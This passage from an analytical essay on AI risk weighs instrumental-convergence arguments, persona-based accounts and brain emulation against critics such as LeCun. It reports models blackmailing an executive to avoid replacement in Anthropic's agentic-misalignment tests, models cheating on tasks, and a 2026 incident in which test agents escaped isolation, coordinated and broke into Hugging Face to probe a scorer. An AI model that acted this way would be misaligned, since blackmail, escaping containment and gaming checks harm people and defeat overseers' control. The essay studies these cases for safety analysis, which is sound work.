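Critics of the case for AI risk also often assume that machines will be unlike us. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Among our primate ancestors, intelligence helped individuals gain status, and status helped them leave more offspring. A machine has no such history, so engineers could make it intelligent without giving it a drive to dominate. LeCun has also pointed to orangutans, which are clever but mostly solitary and show little interest in dominating others. Pinker similarly wrote that people who fear AI project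 the psychology of an aggressive male onto intelligence in general.

Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this. An AI without our evolutionary history would lack inborn compassion as well as an inborn lust for power. A copied human brain would be an exception, because it would start with both. Zador and LeCun rule out one way a machine could become dangerous, and their argument is strong against the film scenario in which robots resent their makers.

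LeCun still holds this relaxed view. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) reports that LeCun isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and has "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents acted without permission, which he blames on poor oversight and design. At a discussion in Seoul later in October, according to iNews24, he called an AI takeover science fiction, said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and argued that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful AI to appear suddenly. The last two points are about AI's abilities rather than its motives. If AI becomes smart enough, the first of them will no longer apply, and the argument about evolution will have to be convincing without it.

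### Power as a means

The main reply to LeCun is that a machine could seek power without any drive to dominate. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to protect itself, acquire resources, improve its own abilities and keep its goal from changing. Even a chess-playing robot would have a reason to resist being turned off, because it can't win games while it is off. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

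Stuart Russell put the point to LeCun in an online debate in 2019, using a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even without a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. LeCun replied that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such an objective without adding terms that forbid harm. Both men accepted that a badly specified objective could be dangerous, so their dispute had moved from whether machines resemble people to how hard it would be to write a safe objective. Russell thinks people routinely fail to state everything they care about, while LeCun regards the problem as ordinary engineering, in which designers find and correct mistakes as they go.

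Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They modelled an agent that moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. Apart from a scaling factor, they defined the agent's power in a state s as:

Power(s) = average over reward functions R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for s itself, and V_R(s) is the most reward the agent could expect from s onwards. An agent therefore has a lot of power in a state from which it could do well at many goals.

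Suppose the agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four final states gets a random reward from the same distribution, shutdown is best for only a quarter of reward functions, and staying on is best for the rest. If staying on gave access to 99 final states, shutdown would be best for only 1% of reward functions. The theorem extends this reasoning to any environment with suitable symmetries.

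The result has the same weakness as counting minds, because it averages over random goals and developers don't choose goals at random. It also assumes an agent that acts perfectly, and the tendency can disappear if rewards depend on the agent's actions instead of only on the state it reaches. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to many imperfect decision procedures. But Turner has also argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce a system that wants reward. In his view, rewards strengthen whatever habits of thought came before them, so a theorem about perfect reward-seekers may apply to few trained systems.

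The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) used decision theory to test Bostrom's thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*. He found that even random desires create a bias towards preserving those desires, leaving less to chance and keeping more choices open. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. He concluded that the biases he found support a prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

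So neither result shows that an AGI would probably seek power. That leaves the coffee robot's reasoning, which applies to any system that plans well, pursues a goal and hasn't also been given the goal of staying under human control.

### How strongly would it pursue its goals?

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that many systems would fit that description. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she distinguishes a utility maximiser, which always chooses whatever best satisfies one fixed evaluation of outcomes, from looser kinds of agent. No physical system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are intractable. She imagines a household robot made entirely of reflexes, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do so, such as acquiring a mining company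 to help.

Grace also doubts that customers want maximisers. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. If maximisers are as dangerous as the argument for AI risk implies, milder versions of the same problem would put users off long before humans lost control of the world.

Even a committed agent may have little use for world domination. Someone trying to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to improve their chess. Grace wants romance in her life, and notes that taking over the universe would help if it took no effort, but it would take an enormous amount. Suppose an agent gets value v from doing its job normally, V from a successful takeover and nothing from a failed one. Takeover is worthwhile only if its probability of success is greater than v/V. An agent that can get 95% of what it wants by doing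 its job needs a chance of success above 95%. An agent with a limitless goal might get only a thousandth of what it wants from its job, and then even a 1% chance would be enough.

This is the most useful objection to instrumental convergence because it identifies what makes an agent dangerous. A dangerous agent has long-term goals that are hard to satisfy and a real chance of success. LeCun's safeguard terms could reduce the danger by making a takeover less valuable to the agent, and better security could reduce it by lowering p, the probability that a takeover would succeed. But p rises as an AI becomes more capable, so an AI that behaved well while weak might have different incentives later.

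Grace's point about demand now looks weaker than her others. In August 2022, before ChatGPT was released, she suggested that the market might prefer systems that transform an input without pursuing anything in the world. Companies have since built agents that work for days towards an objective. These may still be loose agents in her sense, but customers clearly want systems that pursue goals. Grace herself concluded that it was reasonable to worry about AI, though she didn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

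She also questioned whether trained systems would end up with very alien values. Software that has learned from many photographs almost never draws a face without a nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Software that learned values from many human examples might similarly get them approximately right. This argument assumes that approximate copies of human values would be safe, but people's behaviour includes a lot of lying and cruelty.

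### Learning human failings

In a third account of AI risk, the danger comes from what machines learn from us. Training on human text might give a system vanity, spite or a fear of death as well as human knowledge, or at least a habit of acting like a character with those traits.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at Anthropic, develop the idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, an LLM first learns to simulate many characters, because predicting text requires predicting the people in it. Further training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. The full post compares the LLM to an actor or author whose characters come from real people and fiction. This account would explain some odd behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives the example of Claude telling staff it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and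 a red tie.

The best evidence comes from cases where training a model to do one bad thing changed its behaviour in general. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including remarks that AIs should enslave humans. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a class on security, so that writing it no longer suggested a malicious author.

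Anthropic found a similar effect when it trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks. Claude also engaged in sabotage and talked of world domination, according to the summary in persona-garden-patch's *Anthropic (2026) The Persona Selection Model*. The effect mostly went away when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which again fits the idea that the model learns what kind of character it is. A weakness of the account is that fiction contains nearly every kind of character, so it can explain almost any behaviour after the event. It is more convincing when it predicts which change to the training will matter, as in Betley's control experiment.

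If the persona account is right, anthropomorphism isn't always an error. Marks and his colleagues recommend it for predicting how an AI assistant will behave, and they want developers to add good AI characters to the training data. Yudkowsky's warning about imagining oneself in the machine's place would apply less to LLMs than to most of the possible minds he describes, though it would apply more to later systems if reinforcement learning moved them further from their human sources.

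Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment" are the best-known demonstration that models can behave like badly behaved employees. Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models from several companies in fictional offices, where they could read and send email. In one scenario, the model had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. It read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had a different goal, and also that he was having an affair. Some of the blackmail rates were:

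| Model | Runs in which it blackmailed the executive |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

When the models faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between goals, they left the executive alone, but either one was enough to make some of them misbehave. Explicit instructions not to do such things reduced blackmail but didn't eliminate it. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces passages in which Anthropic reported that models from every provider it tested misbehaved this way at least sometimes, but that it knew of no case in real use.

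Critics pointed out that the scenario was contrived, because the researchers presented the model with a secret and a deadline and left it few ways to protect its goal other than blackmail. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on anecdotes, lacked proper controls and read human intentions into what they saw. The models may also have recognised a story and continued it in the expected way. That explanation doesn't easily account for the fact that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was a test. But what a model states isn't a reliable guide to what it has detected.

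These rates don't estimate how often an AI would blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. We also can't tell from them whether the blackmail came from instrumental convergence or learned human failings. A model that can't promote American industry after it is replaced has an instrumental reason to prevent its replacement, but it may also have learned to resist from human fiction, which is full of characters, including AIs, who fight to avoid being replaced.

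### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents did something comparable in the real world. During an OpenAI test of hacking ability, agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

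Many of the agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers by cheating, but they believed an automatic scorer would check their methods. Wijk and colleagues judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand that scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check methods, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

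The investigators had an AI system tag the reasons that 100 of the agents gave in their written reasoning for joining. The tags included:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Access and tools for the group to share | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

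About 60% of the agents were tagged as mainly trying to learn about the scorer, but the investigators didn't have time to check the tags in detail. The agents' reasoning may also be misleading, as Claude's account of how it adds numbers was.

A wish to dominate is the weakest explanation for the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of the investigation, notes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, even while they were trying to fool the scorer. LeCun and Zador would expect this. But LeCun was wrong to tell Fortune that "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and the investigators found no agent that had concluded the attack was permitted. The agents were trying to get a passing score, which isn't the same as doing what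 OpenAI had asked.

LeCun's claim that such incidents are preventable is better supported. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test ran without many of the safeguards the company uses in its products. In later tests, using the software and instructions from ChatGPT could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer. Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, similarly argues in a column published by the university that anthropomorphism has protected OpenAI's technical blunders from scrutiny, and that the company needs a better reward function. She may be right, but people worried about alignment are concerned about this same problem, that a reward function can train a system to pursue the wrong goal.

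Instrumental convergence explains more of what happened. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and other capabilities that might be useful to the group. Nobody had given them that goal, and they didn't need an evolved drive to adopt it. ndurner's *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t* relays the more reassuring view that the agents were misaligned only in their means, because their only goal was to complete their tasks. It also cites the researcher Herbie Bradley, who thinks that cheating for reward doesn't imply the more dangerous parts of instrumental convergence, such as self-preservation and resistance to correction.

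Bradley is right that the incident provides little evidence for those parts. Some agents even ended their own runs, or ruined their chance of passing, to get information for the others. This is evidence against a human-like fear of death, but weaker evidence against Omohundro's argument, which treats survival as valuable only as a means. Several of these agents believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so they had little left to protect. The distinction between means and ends is less reassuring, because instrumental convergence was always a claim about means, and it applies even to the coffee robot, whose only goal is coffee.

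As a group, the agents behaved in ways that resemble human failings. They pressured reluctant members to keep their promises and took orders from self-appointed coordinators. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because the attack was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. This resembles the behaviour seen in obedience experiments, which are described in the kind of human writing the model was trained on. The cheating needs a different explanation. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then reinforced it. This is closer to Karpathy's point that LLMs learn to guess what a task rewards. OpenAI also traces the agents' unauthorised cooperation to earlier training in teams, so some of what looks like human loyalty may have come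 from that training.

The incident therefore best fits a limited form of instrumental convergence, in which the agents' goal came from training and some of their social behaviour may have come from people. It doesn't support the view that AI will be an alien mind with a random goal, or the view that it will crave power as humans do. But some agents read the messages, wrote that the attack was clearly unethical and refused to take part.

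## Would a brain emulation or a brain-like AGI be safer?

If AGI would be dangerous because its goals differ from ours, one that starts with human goals might be safer. A brain emulation would start with them, but a brain-like AGI might not, because its designers could copy how the brain learns without copying what people care about.

### The case for emulation

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that AGI could change the world so much that most of the possible changes would kill us. Someone designing an AGI from scratch has to pick one of the few sets of values that would leave people alive, whereas an emulation would already have the values of the person it copies. Salamon also calls emulations "relatively known quantities". Because they would behave more or less like people, society could prepare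 many safety measures before they arrived.

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that psychologists and psychiatrists could screen emulations for antisocial tendencies, but could not do this for an AGI with an alien design. Brains tolerate small disturbances, so minor copying errors might do little harm. One bad emulation of ordinary ability would be like one more bad person among billions of people, none of whom has taken over the world.

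An emulation's safety depends on how accurate the copy is. Damage to the front of the brain can make someone callous or reckless while leaving their measured intelligence almost intact, so a flawed emulation could pass tests of ability and still be more callous or reckless than the original person. Nick Bostrom expected crude emulations, with distorted but roughly human minds, to come before faithful ones.

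Salamon also thinks emulation could give researchers more time to make later AI safe. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did. If a project with the same lead could run emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of working time before a rival caught up. At 100 times human speed, they would have 400 years.

She makes this conditional on having plenty of hardware, and the amount needed is very large. One emulation running at human speed would need an estimated 10,000 of today's best AI chips, so a hundred emulated researchers running 1,000 times faster would need a billion. Chips will improve, and the estimate may be too high, but the first emulations may well run no faster than the people they were copied from.

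Fast researchers would also have to wait for everything that didn't speed up with them. To someone thinking 1,000 times faster, a 30-day training run would seem to last 82 years. Salamon counts slow computers as an advantage, because emulations could keep a closer watch on the AI programs they were testing. But slow computers would also force them to spend most of the 4,000 years thinking rather than testing, and nobody knows how much of the AI safety problem they could solve that way. Nobody knows what centuries of work would do to a human mind either. The project could restart tired researchers from a saved copy, but they would forget whatever they had learned since it was made.

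### Copying, editing and competition

Salamon herself worries that copies of a single person could form a clan and take over, either by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking into computers to run more copies. Experimenters could also edit emulated brains, try many variations and copy whichever worked best. She warns that edited brains could "become inhuman fast".

A government could keep restarting its emulated citizens from a moment when they were loyal. Salamon suggests using a similar technique for safety. A project would repeatedly test the same emulated person from the same starting state, then confine them to a carefully designed role. She admits the idea is somewhat dystopian and that moral objections might prevent it.

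Competition could erode human values even if nobody intended it. Salamon cites an essay by Bostrom about a world where engineers can separate job skills from the traits that normally come with them. An emulation that never missed its family might work longer hours, and a firm that employed such emulations could undercut one that didn't. Eth wants projects to upload particularly ethical people, but he concedes that in an economy like the one Robin Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, selection for profit would presumably matter much more than who was uploaded first.

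Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has helped start several organisations concerned with AI risk, raised a related worry at a 2019 workshop. He suggested that giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some other advantage, which could lead to very capable emulations that aren't quite human (Wiley 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). So the argument that emulations are a known quantity is much stronger for the first ones than for their successors.

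Salamon still thought that developing emulation first would probably improve humanity's chances. She was least sure whether anyone could make it come first.

### Whether computers are secure

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, link the danger to computer security. They think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers' processing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal. Emulations need computers to run, so a group that could seize computers could quickly multiply its workforce and use the extra workers to seize more computers.

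Whether researchers should publish their methods also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that openness would make emulation safer if computers can be kept secure, and might make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favoured open research because they saw some reason to expect security. That expectation has looked more doubtful since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, although defenders will also have better AI by the time anyone can emulate a person.

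Poor security would also undermine Salamon's argument about time. The Soviet Union had spies in the American atomic bomb project. A rival that stole a working emulation could immediately put the same emulated researchers to work.

Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Salamon's 4,000 years instead require processors fast enough to put the leading project far ahead of everyone else. A policy can't have both advantages in full, because slow hardware that gives the world time to adapt would give a careful project little extra working time. Fast hardware would give that project centuries, but a reckless project would gain the same time if it got there first.

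They also suggest, with less confidence, that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because more emulations would then exist at the start, which could make it harder for copies of one person to dominate.

### Bostrom's two objections

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom gave two reasons for doubting that emulation should come first, which Eth summarises and tries to answer. One is that research towards emulation might produce brain-like AGI before an emulation. Bostrom considered brain-like AGI the most dangerous of the main routes. It would be messier than an AI engineered from scratch, and therefore harder to align, and unlike an emulation it wouldn't inherit a particular person's compassion. Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, in which expected safety first falls as a design becomes more like a brain, then rises well above where it began once the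 likeness is close enough to include human values.

Bostrom likewise predicted in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that efforts at emulation "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" (AI modelled on the brain) before they achieved even a crude emulation. Salamon had also noticed that emulation needs better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and that progress in any of them would help people build brain-like AGI.

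Anders Sandberg and Randal Koene, who runs the Carboncopies Foundation for research on emulation, were less worried at the 2019 workshop. Wiley explains that an emulation has to reproduce what neurons do at a low level, which needn't reveal the algorithms that make a brain intelligent. Someone can accurately copy a book in a language they can't read. But copying a brain is harder, and when an early emulation failed, its builders would want to know what each circuit was supposed to do, which is the knowledge that brain-like AGI needs. Eth's answer is to favour tools that help emulation more than brain-like AGI, such as tiny probes that could record activity inside the synapses of a living brain.

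Bostrom also objects that a second dangerous transition would follow emulation. The brain's structure limits how far anyone can improve an emulation, so AI without those limits would eventually become more powerful, and humanity would have to survive its arrival too. If AI came first and went well, emulations could follow without adding much risk.

This comparison can be written as a formula. Let *e* be the risk of existential catastrophe from emulation, *b* the risk from later AI if humanity survives emulation, and *a* the risk if AI comes first. The total risk with emulation first is:

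e + (1 − e)b

The factor (1 − e) is there because later AI can only cause a catastrophe if emulation hasn't already caused one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *e* is 5% and *a* is 20%. Emulation first is better only if

0.05 + 0.95b < 0.20

which means that *b* must be below about 15.8%. If emulations did nothing to make later AI safer, *b* would still be 20% and the total would be 24%. They would have to reduce the later risk by about a fifth just to make up for the risk they added. If they halved it to 10%, the total would be 14.5%. With *e* at 10% instead, *b* would have to be below about 11%.

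Eth thinks emulations would reduce the later risk by enough. They could be cleverer and faster than the people who would otherwise build AGI, and they could give an AI far more human feedback to learn values from. He argues that if such a team couldn't build AGI safely, ordinary humans would be even less likely to do so. That is true of a careful team, but emulation would speed up careless teams too, and Eth acknowledges that the more competitive economy Hanson describes might push firms to neglect safeguards. So whether *b* falls depends mainly on who has the emulations and how much of their lead they are willing to give up for safety.

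The formula also leaves out Bostrom's other objection, that a push for emulation could produce brain-like AGI instead. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that brain-like AGI would carry a 30% risk if it came first. Compared with the original 20%, a successful push for emulation would lower the risk by 5.5 percentage points (to 14.5%), while a push that led to brain-like AGI would raise it by 10. Encouraging emulation would then make sense only if it were at least 1.8 times as likely to produce emulation as brain-like AGI. It may most likely produce neither, since emulation looks decades away and other AI could easily arrive first.

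### Learning and steering

Brain-like AGI might be less dangerous than Bostrom thought if its designers could give it human motives on purpose. Steven Byrnes has worked out in more detail than most what this would involve. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning:

1. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex. It starts out producing useless signals, such as random twitches, and gradually learns to predict the world and act in it.
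2. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, does what the genes specify. It makes a cold person get goosebumps, and it reacts to simple signs of danger, food or other people.
3. The steering part also sends rewards to the learning part, which learns to do whatever brings more of them. These rewards are a person's innate drives.
4. Over the years, innate drives and learned knowledge combine to produce goals that no gene describes, such as getting out of debt.

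On this account, a squirrel and a person could have roughly similar learning algorithms and still want very different things. Byrnes imagines that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts, while a person's rewards gaining status. A clearer case is a single learning program that can master either chess or Go, depending on which game its designers reward it for winning.

An AGI developer would have to reproduce the learning part of the brain, but only a little of the steering part. Byrnes expects that the system would need curiosity, at least early on, and perhaps an inclination to pay attention to human language and activity. It wouldn't need the drives behind compassion, guilt or fairness, and nobody knows in detail how the brain produces them. He therefore expects developers to leave those drives out and reward the system for whatever they want done, such as increasing a company's bank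 balance. This would work while the system was weak, but once it was clever enough, it might find that hacking the bank was more effective than making sales.

For now, developers can turn off a system that misbehaves, change its rewards and try again. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes predicts that this method will stop working once a system plans well enough to treat being switched off as an obstacle. The result would be an AGI that learns like a human but doesn't care whether people live or die.

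Byrnes argues that intelligence doesn't require compassion, citing high-functioning sociopaths, who can carry out elaborate plans and understand ethics well enough to answer questions about it without being motivated by it. The example is persuasive about compassion, but it is weaker evidence that a system could do without any social drives, because sociopaths have some of them and, as he says, are more interested in manipulating people than objects. They also grew up among people who had the usual social drives.

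Byrnes's division of the brain is also controversial. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises it as a remarkable synthesis, and Byrnes says the neuroscientists Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins hold similar views. But many evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, think that evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex. If some of our social nature is in the cortex, engineers who copied how the cortex works might copy some of that nature too, and compassion would be harder to leave out by accident.

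Hawkins accepts a similar division but draws the opposite conclusion about risk. He argues that the cortex has no goals of its own and is no more dangerous than a map. In his view, problematic drives such as greed come from older parts of the brain, which he doesn't intend to copy. Byrnes replies that a cortex without goals wouldn't do anything useful, so developers will have to attach some source of motivation. The system's safety then depends on that source, which Hawkins's argument leaves out.

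Byrnes thinks LLMs mostly follow instructions sensibly because they learned by imitating human text, and that this method won't carry over to a brain-like system that learns from rewards. If he is right, a brain-like AGI could have less humanlike motives than an LLM even though it learns in a more human way, so how closely an AI's learning algorithm resembles the brain's is a poor guide to how human its motives will be.

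### Controlled and social-instinct AGI

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 12. Two paths forward*, also revised in January 2026, Byrnes describes two ways to make a brain-like AGI safe. To build a controlled AGI, designers would decide what it should try to do, such as obey its supervisor or design a better solar cell without causing a disaster, then find rewards and other methods that reliably produce that motive. To build a social-instinct AGI, they would work out which brain circuits underlie human social and moral feelings and build similar drives into the machine. They wouldn't know exactly what goals it would form but would have some reason to trust the process, because it often leads to kindness in people.

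| | Controlled AGI | Social-instinct AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What designers choose | Its goals | The drives from which its goals develop |
| Why they might trust it | They know what it is trying to do | Similar drives often make people kind |
| Main difficulty | Nobody knows how to instil a chosen goal reliably | Nobody fully understands the drives, and the machine would differ from people in other ways |

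Byrnes is somewhat more optimistic about the feasibility of social-instinct AGI than controlled AGI, since humans are an example of something like social-instinct AGI and there is no natural example of controlled AGI. He recommends working on both, partly because they can be combined. For example, a machine built to do a specific task might also have social instincts in case its training went wrong.

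Designers of a social-instinct AGI could try to improve on human instincts. Byrnes thinks that compassion for friends and pleasure in an enemy's suffering come from separate circuits, so designers might strengthen the first and remove the second. He expects side effects, though, and some good and bad instincts may be impossible to separate.

Byrnes doesn't expect a brain-like AGI to resemble a person in every respect, which weakens the argument from human example. It would probably have an incomplete set of human drives, a very different childhood and perhaps ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain. Designers would need a theory of how instincts and experience combine to form a conscience, and they don't have one. Competition could also favour selfish systems over generous ones, as it could with emulations.

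If an AGI lacked the right instincts, a good upbringing wouldn't make up for it. Byrnes notes that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees in loving homes, sometimes with gruesome results. Even with the right instincts, an AGI that kept learning would keep changing after its upbringing ended, as people do in adulthood.

Upbringing might also be slow. A brain-like system that learned 1,000 times faster than a person could gain 20 years of experience in about a week, but 5,000 hours of conversation with a human parent would add about 30 weeks, even if they talked day and night. Developers in a race would be tempted to skip the conversation. Byrnes suggests that several copies could talk to different people at once and then combine what they had learned, or that the system could learn mostly by watching videos of people, but he doesn't claim to know that either would work.

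### Predicting a machine as if it were a person

David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly are more hopeful about brain-like AGI. In *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017), they argue that if engineers build a system to think as people do, human psychology is relevant evidence about how it will behave and what might go wrong. They agree that most other designs shouldn't be treated as human. They also answer the objection that brain-like AGI is too messy to be safe. They think nobody could verify in advance what any AGI would do in the real world, however tidy its design, and researchers can at least compare a brain-like system with people.

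Jilk and his colleagues propose three safeguards. Designers should give the system drives to care for others and cooperate with them. It should develop among people who treat it well and set a good moral example. And its rewards should diminish as its drives are satisfied, the way food becomes less appealing after a meal.

Diminishing rewards could make a takeover less attractive, because an agent that is nearly satisfied gains little by taking risks to get more. But hunger is unusually easy to satisfy compared with other human drives. Many people who have more money or status than they can use still want more, so a designer would have to choose carefully which human drives to copy.

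Byrnes considers the paper generally reasonable, and he agrees with Jilk and his colleagues that researchers have to understand human social instincts before they try to bring up an AGI. They disagree more about what will happen if nobody makes that effort. Jilk and his colleagues suggest that social drives may be essential to developing human-level cognition, since children learn so much from other people. If so, a brain-like AGI couldn't become intelligent without being somewhat social. Byrnes doubts that social drives are essential, except perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people.

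Even if Jilk and his colleagues are right about this, the social drives an AGI needs to become intelligent may not be the ones that would make it safe. Confidence tricksters are very interested in people they are willing to harm. Similarly, an AGI might have to watch, imitate and talk to people to learn from them, but could do so without caring whether they came to harm. The same problem applies to The Transmitter's suggestion that neuroscience could make AI safer by revealing how people grasp what someone really means. This would help if an AGI misunderstood its instructions, but not if it understood them and had other goals.

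Jilk goes further in a later essay, *Develop anthropomorphic AGI to save humanity from itself*. He thinks that no formula for rewards could capture human interests, and that developers should therefore make the whole system human-like and rear it much as they would a child. Byrnes would probably agree that such a formula is hard to find. But the drives that evolution built into the brain are also a kind of reward function, and designers of a human-like system would still have to write them in code.

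*Position Paper* (2025) similarly argues that expectations about AGI's safety should draw much more on the intelligence of animals, especially humans, because it is the only general intelligence we know of. Human examples might lower those expectations, since parents and governments have never been able to make people reliably obey.

### Shanahan's choice

Murray Shanahan, then professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, argued for human-like AI in a Cambridge lecture in February 2015. According to IBTimes UK, he said that if human-level AI was unstoppable, developers could either build a ruthless optimiser with no moral reasoning or base the machine on human psychology and perhaps on the human brain. He preferred the second option "in the hope that it will lead to a form of harmonious co-existence". He said that to understand the world as people do, a machine would need to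 recognise others, communicate, form relationships and feel empathy. He feared that commercial and military competition would favour ruthless optimisers.

Shanahan's two options now look incomplete, because LLMs don't fit neatly into either. His argument also depends on how much of human psychology a design would include. Byrnes's bank-balance machine would learn in a brain-like way but still be the ruthless optimiser that Shanahan wanted to avoid.

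Shanahan also recognised a moral difficulty. The abstract for his 2015 CSER lecture, *Minds Like Ours*, asks whether we want to create something "not only capable of empathy, but also capable of suffering". He later wrote in *The Space of Possible Minds* that he thought it might be possible to build an AI that was aware of its surroundings but had no emotions and couldn't suffer. That would avoid the moral problem, but it might also remove emotional empathy, on which his argument for safety partly relied.

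Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, call the standard arguments for replicating human intelligence morally unacceptable. They prefer diverse intelligences that complement people and work with them. But they still consider empathy and caring central, so they face much of the same engineering problem as Byrnes and Shanahan. Developers have to find out what makes a mind care about others before they can build that into a different kind of mind.

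### Human motives and unprecedented power

Even a perfect copy of human motives would include some that people have good reason to fear. In a comment on *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader blamed human evil partly on our history as hunters and warriors, and suggested looking to elephants, which are intelligent and don't hunt. Another replied that elephants aren't very intelligent by human standards.

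Compassion has limits too. People devoted to their family and friends have supported wars and massacres against outsiders. An AGI with the same instincts might come to see other machines as its group and humans as outsiders, particularly if it spent most of its time among machines.

Most of the evidence that people can be trusted also comes from people whom others could stop. Stalin and Mao had human brains, and their rule killed millions even though they depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order and eventually grew old and died. Koene opened the 2019 workshop by asking what would happen if one bad actor became an emulation and gained power over everyone. With enough hardware, such a person could fill an army and a civil service with copies of themselves, restart any copy that began to have doubts, and never have to die.

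Choosing a kind person to emulate would reduce the danger, but interviews and a good record show only how someone behaves when they have ordinary power and others can hold them to account. If the selectors misjudged someone and made a million copies, every copy would have the same flaw. Emulating many different people would be safer, as long as someone could stop any of them from making unlimited copies of themselves.

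## How do other designs change the risks?

Most AI developers aren't trying to copy a brain, and an AGI of another design could be safer or more dangerous than a human-like one. The risk depends largely on whether the system pursues goals over long periods, whether people can read its reasoning, whether it keeps learning after release, and whether it learns from people or from reward.

Long-term goals raise the risk because they give a system more reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. A program that answers one question and then stops has no need to gather resources for later. Google DeepMind researchers have studied MONA, a training method that rewards a system only for the near-term results of each step and for an overseer's approval of where the step seems to lead. Steven Byrnes thinks limits like this might reduce the danger, but would also take away the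 long-term planning that people want from an AGI.

Readable reasoning doesn't change what a system is trying to do, but it gives people a chance to notice and step in.

Safety tests are less informative for a system that keeps learning after release. If a system's connections stay fixed, developers can test it before release and expect similar behaviour afterwards, at least in similar situations. A system that keeps learning could pass every test and develop a dangerous behaviour a month later, though it could also lose one.

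A system that learns by imitating people picks up their ordinary decency along with their faults, whereas one trained on reward learns whatever behaviour scores well, which may include cheating.

### LLM agents

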